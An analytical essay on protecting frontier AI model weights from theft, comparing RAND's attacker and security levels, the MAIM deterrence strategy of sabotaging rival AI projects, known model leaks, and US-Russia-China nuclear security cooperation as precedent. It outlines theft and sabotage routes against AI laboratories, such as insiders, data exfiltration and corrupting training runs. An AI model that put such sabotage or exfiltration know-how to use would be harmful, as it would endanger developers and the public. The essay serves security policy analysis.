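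American developers can secure their laboratories without China's consent. They have ample reason to do so, because theft of weights threatens the American lead, as *The Manhattan Trap* points out. Washington would need Beijing for help that only China can give, such as a warning that a gang is running a stolen American model on Chinese servers. China would have good reason to give that warning, because it protects China from the gang. Since the gang already has the model, the warning does little harm to Chinese spying unless it reveals how China's spies found out or leads the developer to close a security hole they were using.

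Varian's result suggests that the leader could gain by paying part of the follower's security costs if the follower benefits less from guarding its laboratories or finds it more expensive. Left to itself, such a follower will choose less security than the two states would choose together. But money or technical help for Chinese laboratories would also strengthen a competitor, which the simple model leaves out.

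A narrower gap between the two countries' models would make the exchange more equal, because neither state could gain much by copying the other's models and each would hold weights about as dangerous as the other's. But Bessent said in May that there would probably be no talks if China were ahead, which suggests that Washington is willing to talk partly because it thinks it is ahead. A narrower gap may therefore also make American officials less interested in a bargain.

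### Why a state might tolerate its rival's leaks

A state that is behind in AI might welcome the leader's poor security. If an insider published an American model, for example, Chinese developers would have a free copy the same day. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that attacks, or the threat of them, can also stop an advanced state from rushing ahead and make a large advantage harder to gain. It calls none of its considerations conclusive, and notes that the success of such attacks would depend on whether AI ends up favouring attackers or defenders in cybersecurity.

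But most leaks would not help the follower. If the insider sold the weights privately to a criminal gang, China would face the danger without getting the model. If he published them, China would get the model, but so would every group that wanted to attack China. A follower that wants the leader's weights would do better to steal them itself and hope that nobody else does. It may therefore want the leader's laboratories to remain vulnerable to spies, but it can't choose who else exploits the weakness. This argument fails only if the follower values having a copy more than it fears the damage, which would be sensible for a government that thinks terrorists could do little with a model.

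A state might also expect terrorists to attack only its rival. Sandler notes that governments judge their own exposure differently, and that terrorist groups when he wrote were relatively united in hating the United States, Israel and the United Kingdom. By his figures, 219 of the 348 international terrorist incidents in 2001 struck American interests. If Chinese officials believed this pattern would hold for attacks using stolen weights, they would expect almost no damage to China and see no reason to share intelligence.

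China is now more of a target for terrorists than it once was. Islamic State's Afghan branch claimed an attack in December 2022 on a Kabul hotel popular with Chinese visitors, and security at home does little to protect citizens and companies abroad. The United States faced this problem earlier. Sandler counts 200 international attacks on American interests in 2000, all of them outside the United States.

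Cyberattacks are even harder to confine to one country. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency. A month later the WannaCry worm, which used one of those tools, locked computers around the world, including at Chinese universities and petrol stations. The US led in cyber weapons, and a leak of its tools harmed its rival within weeks. An engineered contagious disease would be harder still to confine.

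Even a state that escaped the attack might suffer from its consequences. Chan warns that a non-state group could make its attack appear to come from another country. If terrorists attacked the American power grid with a model stolen from a Chinese laboratory, investigators might trace the model to China before they learned of the theft, and Beijing would have to persuade Washington that it was not responsible. The objection is stronger for a local attack with bombs or drones, because the attackers can choose their victims and their identity may be clear.

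## Why security against terrorists also keeps out rival spies

Governments and skilled criminals can use most of the same methods to steal an AI model's weights, so a developer that blocks those methods keeps out both. In principle, a developer could stop terrorists while leaving unblocked the few methods that need a state's resources, which would preserve some of the spying that the United States and China do on each other. In practice, security that stops terrorists differs little from security that stops states, and AI is reducing the difference.

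### RAND's five classes of attacker

The usual scale for comparing thieves comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report (2024) that draws on interviews with 32 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry. It sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and pairs each with a security level (SL1 to SL5) meant to withstand it. The table shortens the definitions reprinted in RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

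| Class | Comparable to | Typical attackers | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | one person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 | hobbyists | SL1 |
| OC2 | one capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with much less | leading criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
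| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, plus state resources | the top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

The classes describe individual operations rather than the organisations that run them. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5, so even they attack most targets with less than their full strength.

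RAND lists 38 ways to get at the weights, in nine groups. Four groups cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, taking over someone's login, breaking the access controls and getting around them. The other five cover attacks on AI software, access to isolated networks or stray signals, physical entry, attacks through suppliers, and recruiting or coercing people. The experts scored from 1 to 5 how likely a single operation of each class would be to succeed with each method against an average technology company. Eight methods scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so they are probably feasible only for states. Most of the other 30 are open to the best non-state attackers, and therefore also to states, because each class by definition has all the abilities of the classes below it.

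This count is only a rough guide because it gives equal weight to a method that thieves use every day and one they use once a decade. The experts also disagreed much more about what states can do than about what weaker attackers can do.

### Defences that work against any thief

Keeping fewer copies of the weights helps against every attacker, because each copy is another place to break into. RAND's SL2 requires developers to store weights only on servers and to monitor every copy. SL3 requires central storage that few people control.

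Limits on access also put the same obstacles in front of a spy's recruit and an employee bribed by a gang. Most researchers need only a model's answers, not its weights, so a developer can give them a software interface that returns answers but cannot export weights. The developer can also require several people to approve any transfer. Some of RAND's experts insisted that at most a few dozen people should be authorized to access the weights, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impractical.

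The size of a model's weights also makes them harder to steal. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the former OpenAI policy researcher Brundage points out that weights run to terabytes and that developers can limit the speed of the cables leaving a data centre. Suppose a data centre sends its customers 100,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, or 0.4 megabytes a second. If its connection could carry no more than that, a thief using all of it would need 29 days to copy out a one-terabyte model, or about eight years if he had to hide in 1% of the traffic. An unrestricted ten-gigabit line could carry the same file in 13 minutes.

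A real data centre also sends out images, logs and software, so its limit on outgoing data would have to be looser. RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some thought them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive.

Staff vetting against terrorists overlaps less with vetting against spies. Monitoring for unusual downloads can catch an insider whoever is paying him, but what to check before hiring depends on the adversary. A gang might exploit an applicant's debts, while a foreign government might put pressure on his relatives. Some vetting failures would let in almost anyone. Constantin reports that outside vendors vetted the roughly 50,000 contractors who used Anthropic's models without biological filters, and that many of those vendors could not have screened out even the least skilled attackers Anthropic worries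 about. Those contractors could use the models but did not hold the weights.

### Defences aimed at states

RAND generally assigns a security measure to the lowest level meant to stop attackers who could use the method it blocks. The measures that first appear at SL4 and SL5 are therefore mostly meant to stop states. They include shielding against the faint signals that equipment gives off, and using hardware to enforce limits that software enforces at lower levels. At SL5 the developer keeps weights on a completely isolated network except when serving customers, buys only from extremely reliable suppliers or makes its own equipment, and gives key staff personal protection. The number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

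Many of these measures would also stop criminals. Confidential computing, for example, uses chip features to protect weights even while the model is running. RAND requires it at SL4, but it would also frustrate a data-centre technician working for a gang. Security against states therefore also protects against gangs, but the reverse is only partly true.

The higher levels require much more. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied the protection of research ideas rather than weights, and found that an organisation could probably adopt their third level and still be recognisable as a company. Their fourth and fifth would require isolated facilities, government-style vetting, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 for weights was impossible at the time and would probably require help from national security agencies. In May 2026 Thiergart, Tzfati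 and colleagues published the first version of a standard for reaching it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. The standard gives builders something to work to, but it is not evidence that anyone has built a data centre that meets it.

### Stopping gangs but not governments

A developer that wanted to stop only criminal gangs would aim for SL3. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* recommends that level for current models because criminals might steal the weights and publish them. On paper, foreign governments could still use eight methods of theft against an SL3 laboratory, along with more elaborate versions of the others.

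Probably no one could set security precisely enough to keep out terrorists but still let in a rival state's spies. Some of RAND's experts thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If the first group is right, a laboratory secure enough to keep out gangs also keeps out spies. If the second is right, a determined state will always get in, so neither government needs to worry about losing its access to the other's laboratories.

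A developer also needs a margin of safety, because RAND's scores describe a single operation and there are many gangs. If the developer stops 95% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Stopping nearly all attempts requires much stronger security than would defeat a typical gang, and the extra protection will also defeat some of the lower-budget state operations.

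AI is giving gangs some of the skills that used to distinguish states. Anthropic (2026) reports that attackers using AI can work faster and against more targets with fewer resources. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026), an essay on American laboratories, the time between discovering a software flaw and confirming a way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. The median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on AISI's hardest simulated network was $168. At that price, the $1 million that RAND allows an OC3 operation would pay for almost 6,000 attempts, though a real laboratory would have a security team defending it.

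AI doesn't give a gang everything a state has, because RAND's definition of OC4 includes legal cover and the ability to intercept communications, which no language model supplies. The gap between gangs and states will probably close fastest in ordinary hacking and slowest in physical operations, supply chains and the recruitment of human agents. As gangs improve, a developer that wants to keep them out will have to adopt some of the measures RAND now reserves for SL4, such as a security team that can find unknown flaws in the developer's own software. Once those flaws are fixed, foreign spies can't use them either.

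Governments' hacking tools also reach people outside government. In the best-known case, thieves published National Security Agency tools in 2017. Insiders can also sell tools more quietly. In October 2025 Peter Williams, a former manager at the American defence contractor L3Harris, pleaded guilty to selling a Russian broker hacking tools meant only for the United States and its allies. A laboratory that leaves a flaw open because only governments can exploit it is relying on every government, contractor and employee involved to keep the method secret. Contract hackers, who work for a state and sometimes for themselves, make secrecy even harder to maintain.

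Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a thief who cannot use a stolen research idea may sell it to someone with more resources. A gang could likewise sell stolen model weights to a rival government, so keeping gangs out also closes one of the ways that government could get a copy.

### The strategy that depends on spying

*Superintelligence Strategy* treats rival spies' access as worth preserving. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it in 2025 with former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect that a state close to building far superior AI would frighten its rivals into sabotaging the project. If every state knows this, none has much reason to try for dominance. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war.

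MAIM requires each state to know what its rivals are building and to be able to damage it. The paper describes a ladder of actions that begins with spying on a developer's messages, staff and buildings. The next step is covert measures, such as degrading a training run or making chips fail more often. After that come open cyberattacks on data centres and power plants, then physical attacks and finally wider hostilities. Stealing weights is one of the covert measures.

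The paper also aims to keep dangerous weights from rogue actors, and recommends security strong enough to stop "well-resourced terrorist organizations and ideological insider threats", which is SL3 in RAND's terms. It calls protection against a superpower implausible. It argues that such protection could take years, would increase the danger of escalation, and would drive away foreign researchers, when Chinese nationals make up more than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies. It considers public release of weights that could help make weapons of mass destruction potentially a far greater threat than a rival superpower's theft of them.

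According to the paper, a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone is enough to spy on most AI companies. RAND tells developers at SL3 to assume that their attackers have such flaws. If a spy can use such a flaw to read a laboratory's messages, so can a skilled gang that buys it.

But a terrorist group needs the weights, whereas a government that wants to deter its rival needs to know how the project is going and to have some way to disrupt it. It can do both without copying the model. It can learn a good deal from employees' conversations and satellite photographs, and can attack a cooling system or a power station from outside the laboratory. Speed limits on outgoing data would make it very hard to remove a terabyte of weights, but would not stop an intruder who had already got inside from corrupting a training run with a few kilobytes of code.

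Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that a company might reasonably aim for the fourth level of security for its weights and only the second for its research ideas. The weaker protection would let a rival government follow the company's progress but would help terrorists much less, because a training method is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to apply it. Brundage, who argues the other side, similarly thinks that developers can protect weights even from states but that the drawbacks of guarding most algorithmic secrets would be too great. His disagreement with *Superintelligence Strategy* is therefore smaller than it looks, since many of the drawbacks the paper describes come from trying to keep a whole project secret.

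The two aims still conflict where sabotage depends on an insider. An employee who can alter the weights may also be able to copy them, and both a rival state and a terrorist group would want to recruit him. Limits on access and programmes against insider threats would deprive both of such a recruit. As laboratories strengthen these defences, MAIM would have to rely more on open cyberattacks and missiles, which are more dangerous than covert sabotage. The paper also suggests reassuring rivals through inspections, possibly by AI systems that report only whether a project is keeping to agreed limits, though it describes that technology as speculative.

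Tolerating theft of the weights conflicts most with keeping them from terrorists. A government that steals a model creates another copy outside the developer's control, protected by whatever security its own agency provides, and someone could then steal that copy. MAIM can work without tolerating such theft, because having a copy of a finished model doesn't stop a rival from building the next one.

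Non-state groups may also come to use sabotage. *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025) cites a finding by the consultancy Gladstone AI that attacks costing less than $20,000, well within an OC3 budget, could paralyse a data centre. If a terrorist group disabled an American data centre at a tense moment, Washington might suspect Beijing. Security against non-state saboteurs would therefore make deterrence safer, although it would also make MAIM harder to carry out.

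### How secure the laboratories are

Outside assessments put the leading American laboratories at about SL3, roughly the level that *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes their security as broadly equivalent to SL3, with some measures closer to SL4. Anthropic, for example, allows only approved programs to run on certain systems and uses its network to limit outgoing data, though RAND recommends that hardware enforce the limit. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimates that most laboratories are finishing SL2 or becoming solid at SL3, and that a few may have started on SL4, but stresses that this is a personal estimate because the companies don't publish their security levels.

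The companies' own documents describe similar aims. Anthropic said that the security measures in its third safety standard, ASL-3, introduced in May 2025, protected weights against non-state attackers. The standard did not cover attacks by states that specifically target the company, or by about ten non-state groups with comparable resources or state backing. Anthropic's revised *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since February, goes further. The blogger Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it requires protection against insiders and recommends that the whole industry guard against even its own chief executives, with SL4 as the reference point. OpenAI's policy calls for extra security during development once a model reaches its "Critical" level of capability, but *Closing the AI Security Gap* finds the details vague or missing.

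Anthropic leaves some passages out of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* to avoid telling attackers too much about its protections. That is sensible, but it means that neither the public nor a foreign government can tell whether the company has met its goals.

The SL3 estimates may also be generous. Arnold describes the laboratories as "the security equivalent of swiss cheese" and cites Gladstone's report, which found significant weaknesses at every level of model development. Besides the cheap attacks on data centres, the report describes Chinese-made parts that could let intruders in, attacks that extract information from a machine's electromagnetic signals or vibrations, and Chinese intelligence operations that probably already reach model weights. An SL3 company should have every SL2 measure in place, including monitoring for configuration errors. Yet in March 2026 Anthropic left nearly 3,000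 unpublished files open to the public through an unsecured data store, according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. The files belonged to its website system, so the error reveals little about how Anthropic stores its weights, but it does suggest that good practice was uneven across the company.

These assessments concern American companies. Public evidence on Chinese laboratories is thinner and consists largely of incidents. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had left a database open to anyone on the internet. Its more than a million log entries included chat histories and secret keys. In 2024 ByteDance, which owns TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of one of its models. An exposed database is a failure at SL1 or SL2, while SL3 is meant to address threats like interference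 by an insider. Neither case shows how Chinese developers protect unpublished weights. Many publish their best models, so they have had less reason to invest in that protection.

### Who was behind the known leaks

RAND counts one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time. Both leaks came from people who already had permission to hold the weights. The other well-known incidents at Western laboratories involved research secrets, files or access.

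| Date | What got out | How | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | weights of Meta's LLaMA | Meta shared them with approved researchers, and a copy appeared online | probably someone with approved access |
| 2023 | details of OpenAI's technology | a hacker entered its internal messaging system | reportedly a private individual |
| January 2024 | weights of a model from the French company Mistral | a customer's employee posted them online | an insider at the customer |
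| 2024 (date of charge) | Google's AI trade secrets | an employee allegedly copied files | an insider, with alleged links to Chinese companies |
| March 2026 | Anthropic's unpublished files and the source code of its Claude Code tool | errors by the company | no attacker |
| April 2026 | use of Anthropic's Mythos Preview | outsiders used access meant for a contractor | an unauthorised group of users |

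None of these incidents required the methods that RAND attributes only to states. Meta and Mistral lost control of their weights by giving copies to other organisations, so keeping fewer copies would have helped more than any advanced hardware. The Google case is the hardest to classify because The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* cites it as a warning about Chinese espionage, but any dishonest employee could have used the alleged method.

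The list includes no theft of weights by a government, a criminal gang or a terrorist group. This is weak evidence that governments haven't stolen any, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. It is somewhat better evidence that gangs haven't, because a gang that stole a frontier model would probably try to sell it or extort the developer, and either would make the theft harder to hide.

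## How nuclear rivals cooperated against nuclear terrorism

The United States, Russia and China have spied on one another's nuclear weapons programmes for decades, but over the same years the United States helped the other two protect weapons or nuclear material from theft and misuse. Most of this help revealed little about how the weapons worked, and it usually ended because of political disputes rather than because it had exposed secrets. These cases are the usual precedent for cooperation on model weights, though weights differ from uranium in ways that limit the comparison.

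### Locks for nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon. Soldiers cannot arm the weapon without a code from their superiors, and later versions of the lock disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. The lock would hinder both a terrorist who stole the weapon and an officer who wanted to use it without orders. In 1962, President Kennedy ordered PALs for American weapons in Europe.

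That December a Pentagon official, John McNaughton, described the locks in a public speech. Washington also shared basic designs with the Soviet Union, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). Both governments saw the benefit of preventing accidental escalation, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. The economist Thomas Schelling thought a twelve-year-old could understand the mechanics within minutes of hearing the idea. The United States gave up almost nothing by helping. The Soviet Union later had comparable locks, but it is unclear how much they owed to American information.

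China also asked for help with PALs, and the United States refused. Siegfried Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, traces the first request to 1982 in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026). Harold Agnew, an earlier director of the laboratory, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur as a private citizen and brought the request back to Washington. The Department of Energy replied that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help, a response Agnew thought very short-sighted.

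The treaty's text only weakly supports the refusal. It forbids nuclear-weapon states from giving anyone nuclear weapons or control of them, and from helping *non-nuclear-weapon* states make them. China had tested a bomb before the treaty's 1967 cut-off, so it counts as a nuclear-weapon state even though it didn't join until 1992. American secrecy law, which restricts what officials may tell foreigners about weapon design, was probably a more serious obstacle.

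Danny Stillman of Los Alamos reported that Chinese scientists asked again in the early 1990s, this time for help with an older generation of PALs. The United States refused, perhaps because officials feared seeming to help Chinese spies so soon after the Tiananmen Square crackdown of 1989. American officials reportedly didn't know how to explain the newer locks without revealing too much about the weapons around them, but that was a poor reason to withhold the older ones. By 1994, Hecker and his colleagues suspected that Russia had given China the help instead.

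RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes from the PAL case that earlier contact between experts can be critical to later cooperation. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding similarly thinks that a lack of such contact made it harder for the Americans to judge what they could safely tell the Chinese. An American scientist recalled that his Chinese counterparts had confused PALs with a different device. But contact alone was not enough, since Washington still refused to help China with PALs in the early 1990s, when Los Alamos scientists had known some of China's weapons scientists for years.

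### Securing Soviet weapons and material

The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, leaving tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and hundreds of tonnes of nuclear material in the hands of governments that could barely pay their guards. Congress set aside $400 million from the defence budget under a law sponsored by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The resulting programme, Cooperative Threat Reduction, paid to dismantle missiles and to transport and store warheads safely.

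The Nunn–Lugar programme had deactivated more than 7,600 strategic warheads and destroyed more than 900 intercontinental missiles by the time Senator Richard Lugar left the Senate in January 2013, according to his office's tally. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus gave up all the nuclear weapons on their territory by 1996. Under a separate deal, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, and sold it as fuel for American power stations between 1993 and 2013.

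These figures mostly measure disarmament, which removes things a terrorist might steal but doesn't guard what remains. Scientists from the American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together to guard the rest, using fences, radiation detectors and inventories. From 1994 to 2005 they also had a narrower agreement on the safety and security of warheads. Under it, American scientists helped Russian ones build an automated system that tracked the location and condition of every weapon across a group of sites.

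Because this system connected to the warheads, the two sides had to protect secrets while building it. The Americans would not describe their designs, but they could tell the Russians which approaches did not work. Participants said this depended on years of earlier collaboration, because each side had to understand the other's hints.

The laboratories developed another method for checking that a sealed container held material from a warhead. Fully measuring the material's radiation would have revealed the plutonium's age, mass and composition, some of which Russian law kept secret. So the scientists built an "information barrier", a shielded device that took the measurement, compared it with a threshold agreed in advance and displayed only "yes" or "no". For example, it could show that the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1 without revealing the ratio. A separate monitor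 shut the device down if it detected tampering. The laboratories demonstrated the barrier at Los Alamos in 2000, but the two governments never used it to verify an agreement.

Sometimes Russia had to reveal more. Soviet weapons tests had left plutonium at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, and scrap-metal scavengers were digging into the tunnels that held it. American, Russian and Kazakh teams spent about 17 years and $150 million sealing the material in place, finishing in 2012. The Americans needed to know what was there, but Russia was reluctant to tell them because the residue held clues to the design of its weapons. It eventually told them because the alternative was to leave the plutonium to the scavengers.

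The United States and Russia kept cooperating on nuclear security despite serious spying scandals. In February 1994 the FBI arrested Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had sold Moscow the names of Soviet citizens working for American intelligence, many of whom were then executed. The two governments still signed their warhead security agreement that December. They also kept working together after the 2001 arrest of Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who had spied for Moscow for two decades.

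Russia's economic recovery and the conflict over Ukraine ended most of the US–Russian cooperation on nuclear security. By the 2010s Russia could pay for its own security and disliked being treated as a recipient of aid. It let the main Nunn–Lugar agreement lapse in June 2013 and accepted a narrower one. In December 2014, nine months after Russia annexed Crimea, Russian officials told the Americans that most of the joint security work inside Russia would end. Congress had also turned against funding that work. Some cooperation continued in other countries, including the return of uranium that Moscow had supplied to their research reactors.

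### The exchanges between American and Chinese laboratories

American and Chinese weapons scientists first met through friendships and unofficial visits. The physicists Ray Nix, later of Los Alamos, and Yang Fujia, of Fudan University in Shanghai, had worked in the same research group in Copenhagen in 1964. Yang visited Los Alamos with a delegation in 1978 and spent the next 16 years arranging visits in both directions. He also got Agnew into Lop Nur.

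Both sides used the visits to learn about each other. Agnew's hosts let him take home rock samples from the test site, and he gave them to Los Alamos. Such samples help scientists estimate the power of an explosion from the tremor it causes. Three of the five Americans who visited Lop Nur in 1990 worked on foreign intelligence, and according to Hecker the Chinese knew it.

Hecker went to China in March 1994 because he worried that its nuclear material might be poorly guarded, as Russia's was. He did not find the turmoil he had seen in Russia, but safety and security practices at the civilian China Institute of Atomic Energy were "lax or non-existent". He and his colleagues also concluded that China relied on careful handling rather than weapon design to prevent accidents. They proposed a programme of exchanges, and the State Department approved one that July.

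The Americans and Chinese held their first workshops in 1996 and began joint projects in 1997. In one two-week course, American specialists taught Chinese scientists how to design physical protection for a storage site. A later workshop covered where to put cameras, alarms and measuring instruments. In June 1998 the two sides spent a week demonstrating a complete protection system at the institute in Beijing. The Americans supplied cameras, metal detectors, encrypted locks and barcodes for tracking material, and the Chinese provided the building, the fencing and instruments that measure nuclear material without damaging it.

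Each government appointed a committee to approve the topics in advance. The Americans checked the backgrounds of Chinese visitors, decided which parts of the laboratories they could enter, and taught their scientists how to respond to sensitive questions. A Chinese institute that works on nuclear testing declined a joint experiment on detecting underground explosions, because the results might have let the Americans calculate the power of past Chinese tests.

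These precautions narrowed the programme. Hecker had wanted it to cover basic science, as a way of building trust, and the safety of the weapons themselves, but the State Department limited it to nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear material. A group drawn from six parts of the government supervised the work. The precautions also weakened relationships between the weapons laboratories. More civilian institutes joined on both sides, and Los Alamos lost the close ties it had built with China's weapons designers.

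The exchanges had small achievements: a demonstration site, a shared glossary of technical terms and some trust. The budget for running and supervising the exchanges paid for the equivalent of about 2.2 full-time staff. At the end of 1998 the participants planned to install the same protections at a working Chinese fuel plant, but the Cox Report ended the exchanges before this happened.

### The Cox Report

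In 1998 the US House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a Republican, to investigate whether American satellite companies had given China missile technology. That October the committee widened its inquiry to espionage at the nuclear weapons laboratories. Three years earlier, a Chinese informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China had detailed information about the W-88, the warhead on American submarine missiles. The committee's classified report, delivered in January 1999, concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons.

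In March *The New York Times* reported a breach at Los Alamos, and two days later the government announced that it had dismissed a scientist there, Wen Ho Lee. Prosecutors charged him with 59 offences over his handling of restricted data, though not with spying, and held him in solitary confinement for about nine months. He pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologised to him. Hecker thinks Lee's security violations were serious, but says nobody has proved the accusations of Chinese espionage at Los Alamos.

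A government panel under Admiral David Jeremiah reviewed the intelligence that spring. It agreed that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage, including basic design information on the W-88, and said this had probably sped up China's work. But it thought China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. It noted that contacts between the laboratories might be valuable for safety and nonproliferation, and asked for a separate study of them. Scholars at Stanford criticized the Cox Report more harshly, finding some of its facts wrong and some of its conclusions unwarranted.

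China did steal secrets, but there is no public evidence that it stole them through the exchanges. The dates also count against that explanation, because the informant came forward in 1995, before the first workshop. They don't rule out a leak during the earlier visits, which began in the 1970s. Hecker is not a neutral witness, since he ran Los Alamos for much of the period and had proposed the exchanges. The Jeremiah panel's findings are better evidence because its members had no such stake and saw the classified material.

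China cut off contact with the Energy Department's laboratories for several years, and American officials and members of Congress also discouraged it. In 2003, when both governments became interested in resuming contact, the Chinese general in charge of weapons research asked for a letter saying that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, who ran the American nuclear security agency, could get the Bush administration to accept "legal" but not "beneficial". The general insisted on both words. China's media had repeated the Cox committee's accusations, and the public had come to believe that the country's celebrated weapons scientists had succeeded by stealing.

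The two sides also wanted different things. Hu Side, a former head of China's weapons academy, told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on nuclear material protection and related subjects. The academy was more interested in basic science, which would help it maintain its weapons without testing them. Direct cooperation with the academy on security never resumed.

### The Olympics and the Beijing centre

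Cooperation with China's civilian institutes did resume. In January 2004 the US energy secretary signed an agreement with China on countering nuclear terrorism. Hecker's Chinese colleagues at first told him that such terrorism was not a problem in China, but the approach of the 2008 Beijing Olympics helped change their minds. American and Chinese teams improved the protection of 11 facilities at eight sites, which together held 7 million curies of radioactive material. They also removed thousands of radioactive sources, of a kind common in medicine and industry, from 13 sites. Terrorists could use such sources in a "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with an ordinary explosive, but could not make a nuclear weapon from them.

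In January 2011 the United States and China agreed to build a Center of Excellence on Nuclear Security near Beijing, and it opened on 18 March 2016. China paid for the buildings and the United States supplied equipment. The centre tests security equipment and trains people from China and the wider region to guard nuclear sites, keep track of material and respond to emergencies. Any civilian plant needs these skills, so neither country had to discuss its weapons.

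Hecker calls the centre one of the most modern of its kind. He also believes the cooperation greatly improved security at *all* Chinese nuclear sites, because civilian experts passed on what they had learned to the weapons complex. Elsewhere in the same history, he admits that the Americans are not sure how much the weapons complex adopted, because they lost direct contact with it after the Cox Report. This more cautious statement is easier to defend. Pan also argues in *A Brief History of U.S.-China Nuclear Diplomacy* that the engagement benefited both countries and global security, but he and Hecker are writing a companion history together, so this is hardly independent support.

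The centre has outlasted the official cooperation that created it. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, says that strategic competition has derailed the official engagement. It helps run a Track 2 dialogue on nuclear security, meaning unofficial talks between experts, which has met several times since 2018, most recently at the centre on 28–29 July 2026. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a separate Stanford programme on protection against nuclear and radiological terrorism that ran from 2014 to 2020. Experts can keep exchanging ideas in this way, but they need their governments to install fences or remove uranium.

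### Chinese-built reactors in Ghana and Nigeria

The United States and China also removed weapons-grade uranium from Ghana and Nigeria. China had designed a small research reactor and sold copies to both countries, as well as to Iran, Pakistan and Syria. Each reactor used about one kilogram of uranium enriched to roughly 90%. Converting a reactor meant replacing its core with one enriched to about 13%, which is useless for a bomb, and sending the old core back to China.

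The China Institute of Atomic Energy worked on the new fuel with Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helped organise the conversions. The institute converted its own prototype first, in 2016. Ghana's reactor followed in 2017. Nigeria's was converted in 2018, after the United States and China had begun a trade war. Nigeria's reactor is in Zaria, a northern city that the Islamist group Boko Haram had attacked.

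Each core contained only about 0.9 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms as roughly the amount needed for a bomb, so a thief would have needed nearly 28 such cores. But removing the cores left neither country with any highly enriched uranium to guard.

This cooperation was easier than the laboratory exchanges. China had to share technical details of a civilian reactor it had already exported, and the United States had to share its experience of converting such reactors. Neither country entered the other's weapons sites. China's customers also had a say in whether their reactors were converted, which is one reason the reactors in Iran, Pakistan and Syria would be much harder to convert.

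### Rules for every country

Four international arrangements supported this work, and the United States, Russia and China joined all of them.

The most binding measure is Resolution 1540, which the UN Security Council passed unanimously in April 2004, soon after the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan admitted selling nuclear technology abroad. It requires every state to outlaw the acquisition of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons by non-state actors and to control related materials. China objected to a clause on stopping suspect ships, and the United States dropped it to win China's vote. More than 180 states have since reported their steps to comply, but the committee that reviews these reports does not conduct inspections or impose penalties.

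The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material originally dealt mainly with material in international transport. In 2005 its members adopted an amendment that also obliges them to protect material used or stored at home, and to make sabotage a crime. The amendment took effect in May 2016, after two-thirds of them had ratified it. China ratified it in 2009, but the United States, which had pressed for it, did not do so until 2015.

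Presidents Bush and Putin launched the Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism in July 2006. It was voluntary, and its members practised detecting smuggled material and responding to attacks. It grew from 13 countries, including China, to 89. Because the United States and Russia co-chaired it, its work stopped when Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

President Obama's four Nuclear Security Summits, from 2010 to 2016, relied on leaders wanting to have something to announce. Countries made their own commitments, such as giving up a stock of uranium, and reported on them at the next summit. The Beijing centre came out of this process. During those years, governments removed or disposed of more than three tonnes of highly enriched uranium and plutonium from about 30 countries. Russia stayed away from the last summit, and nothing has replaced the meetings.

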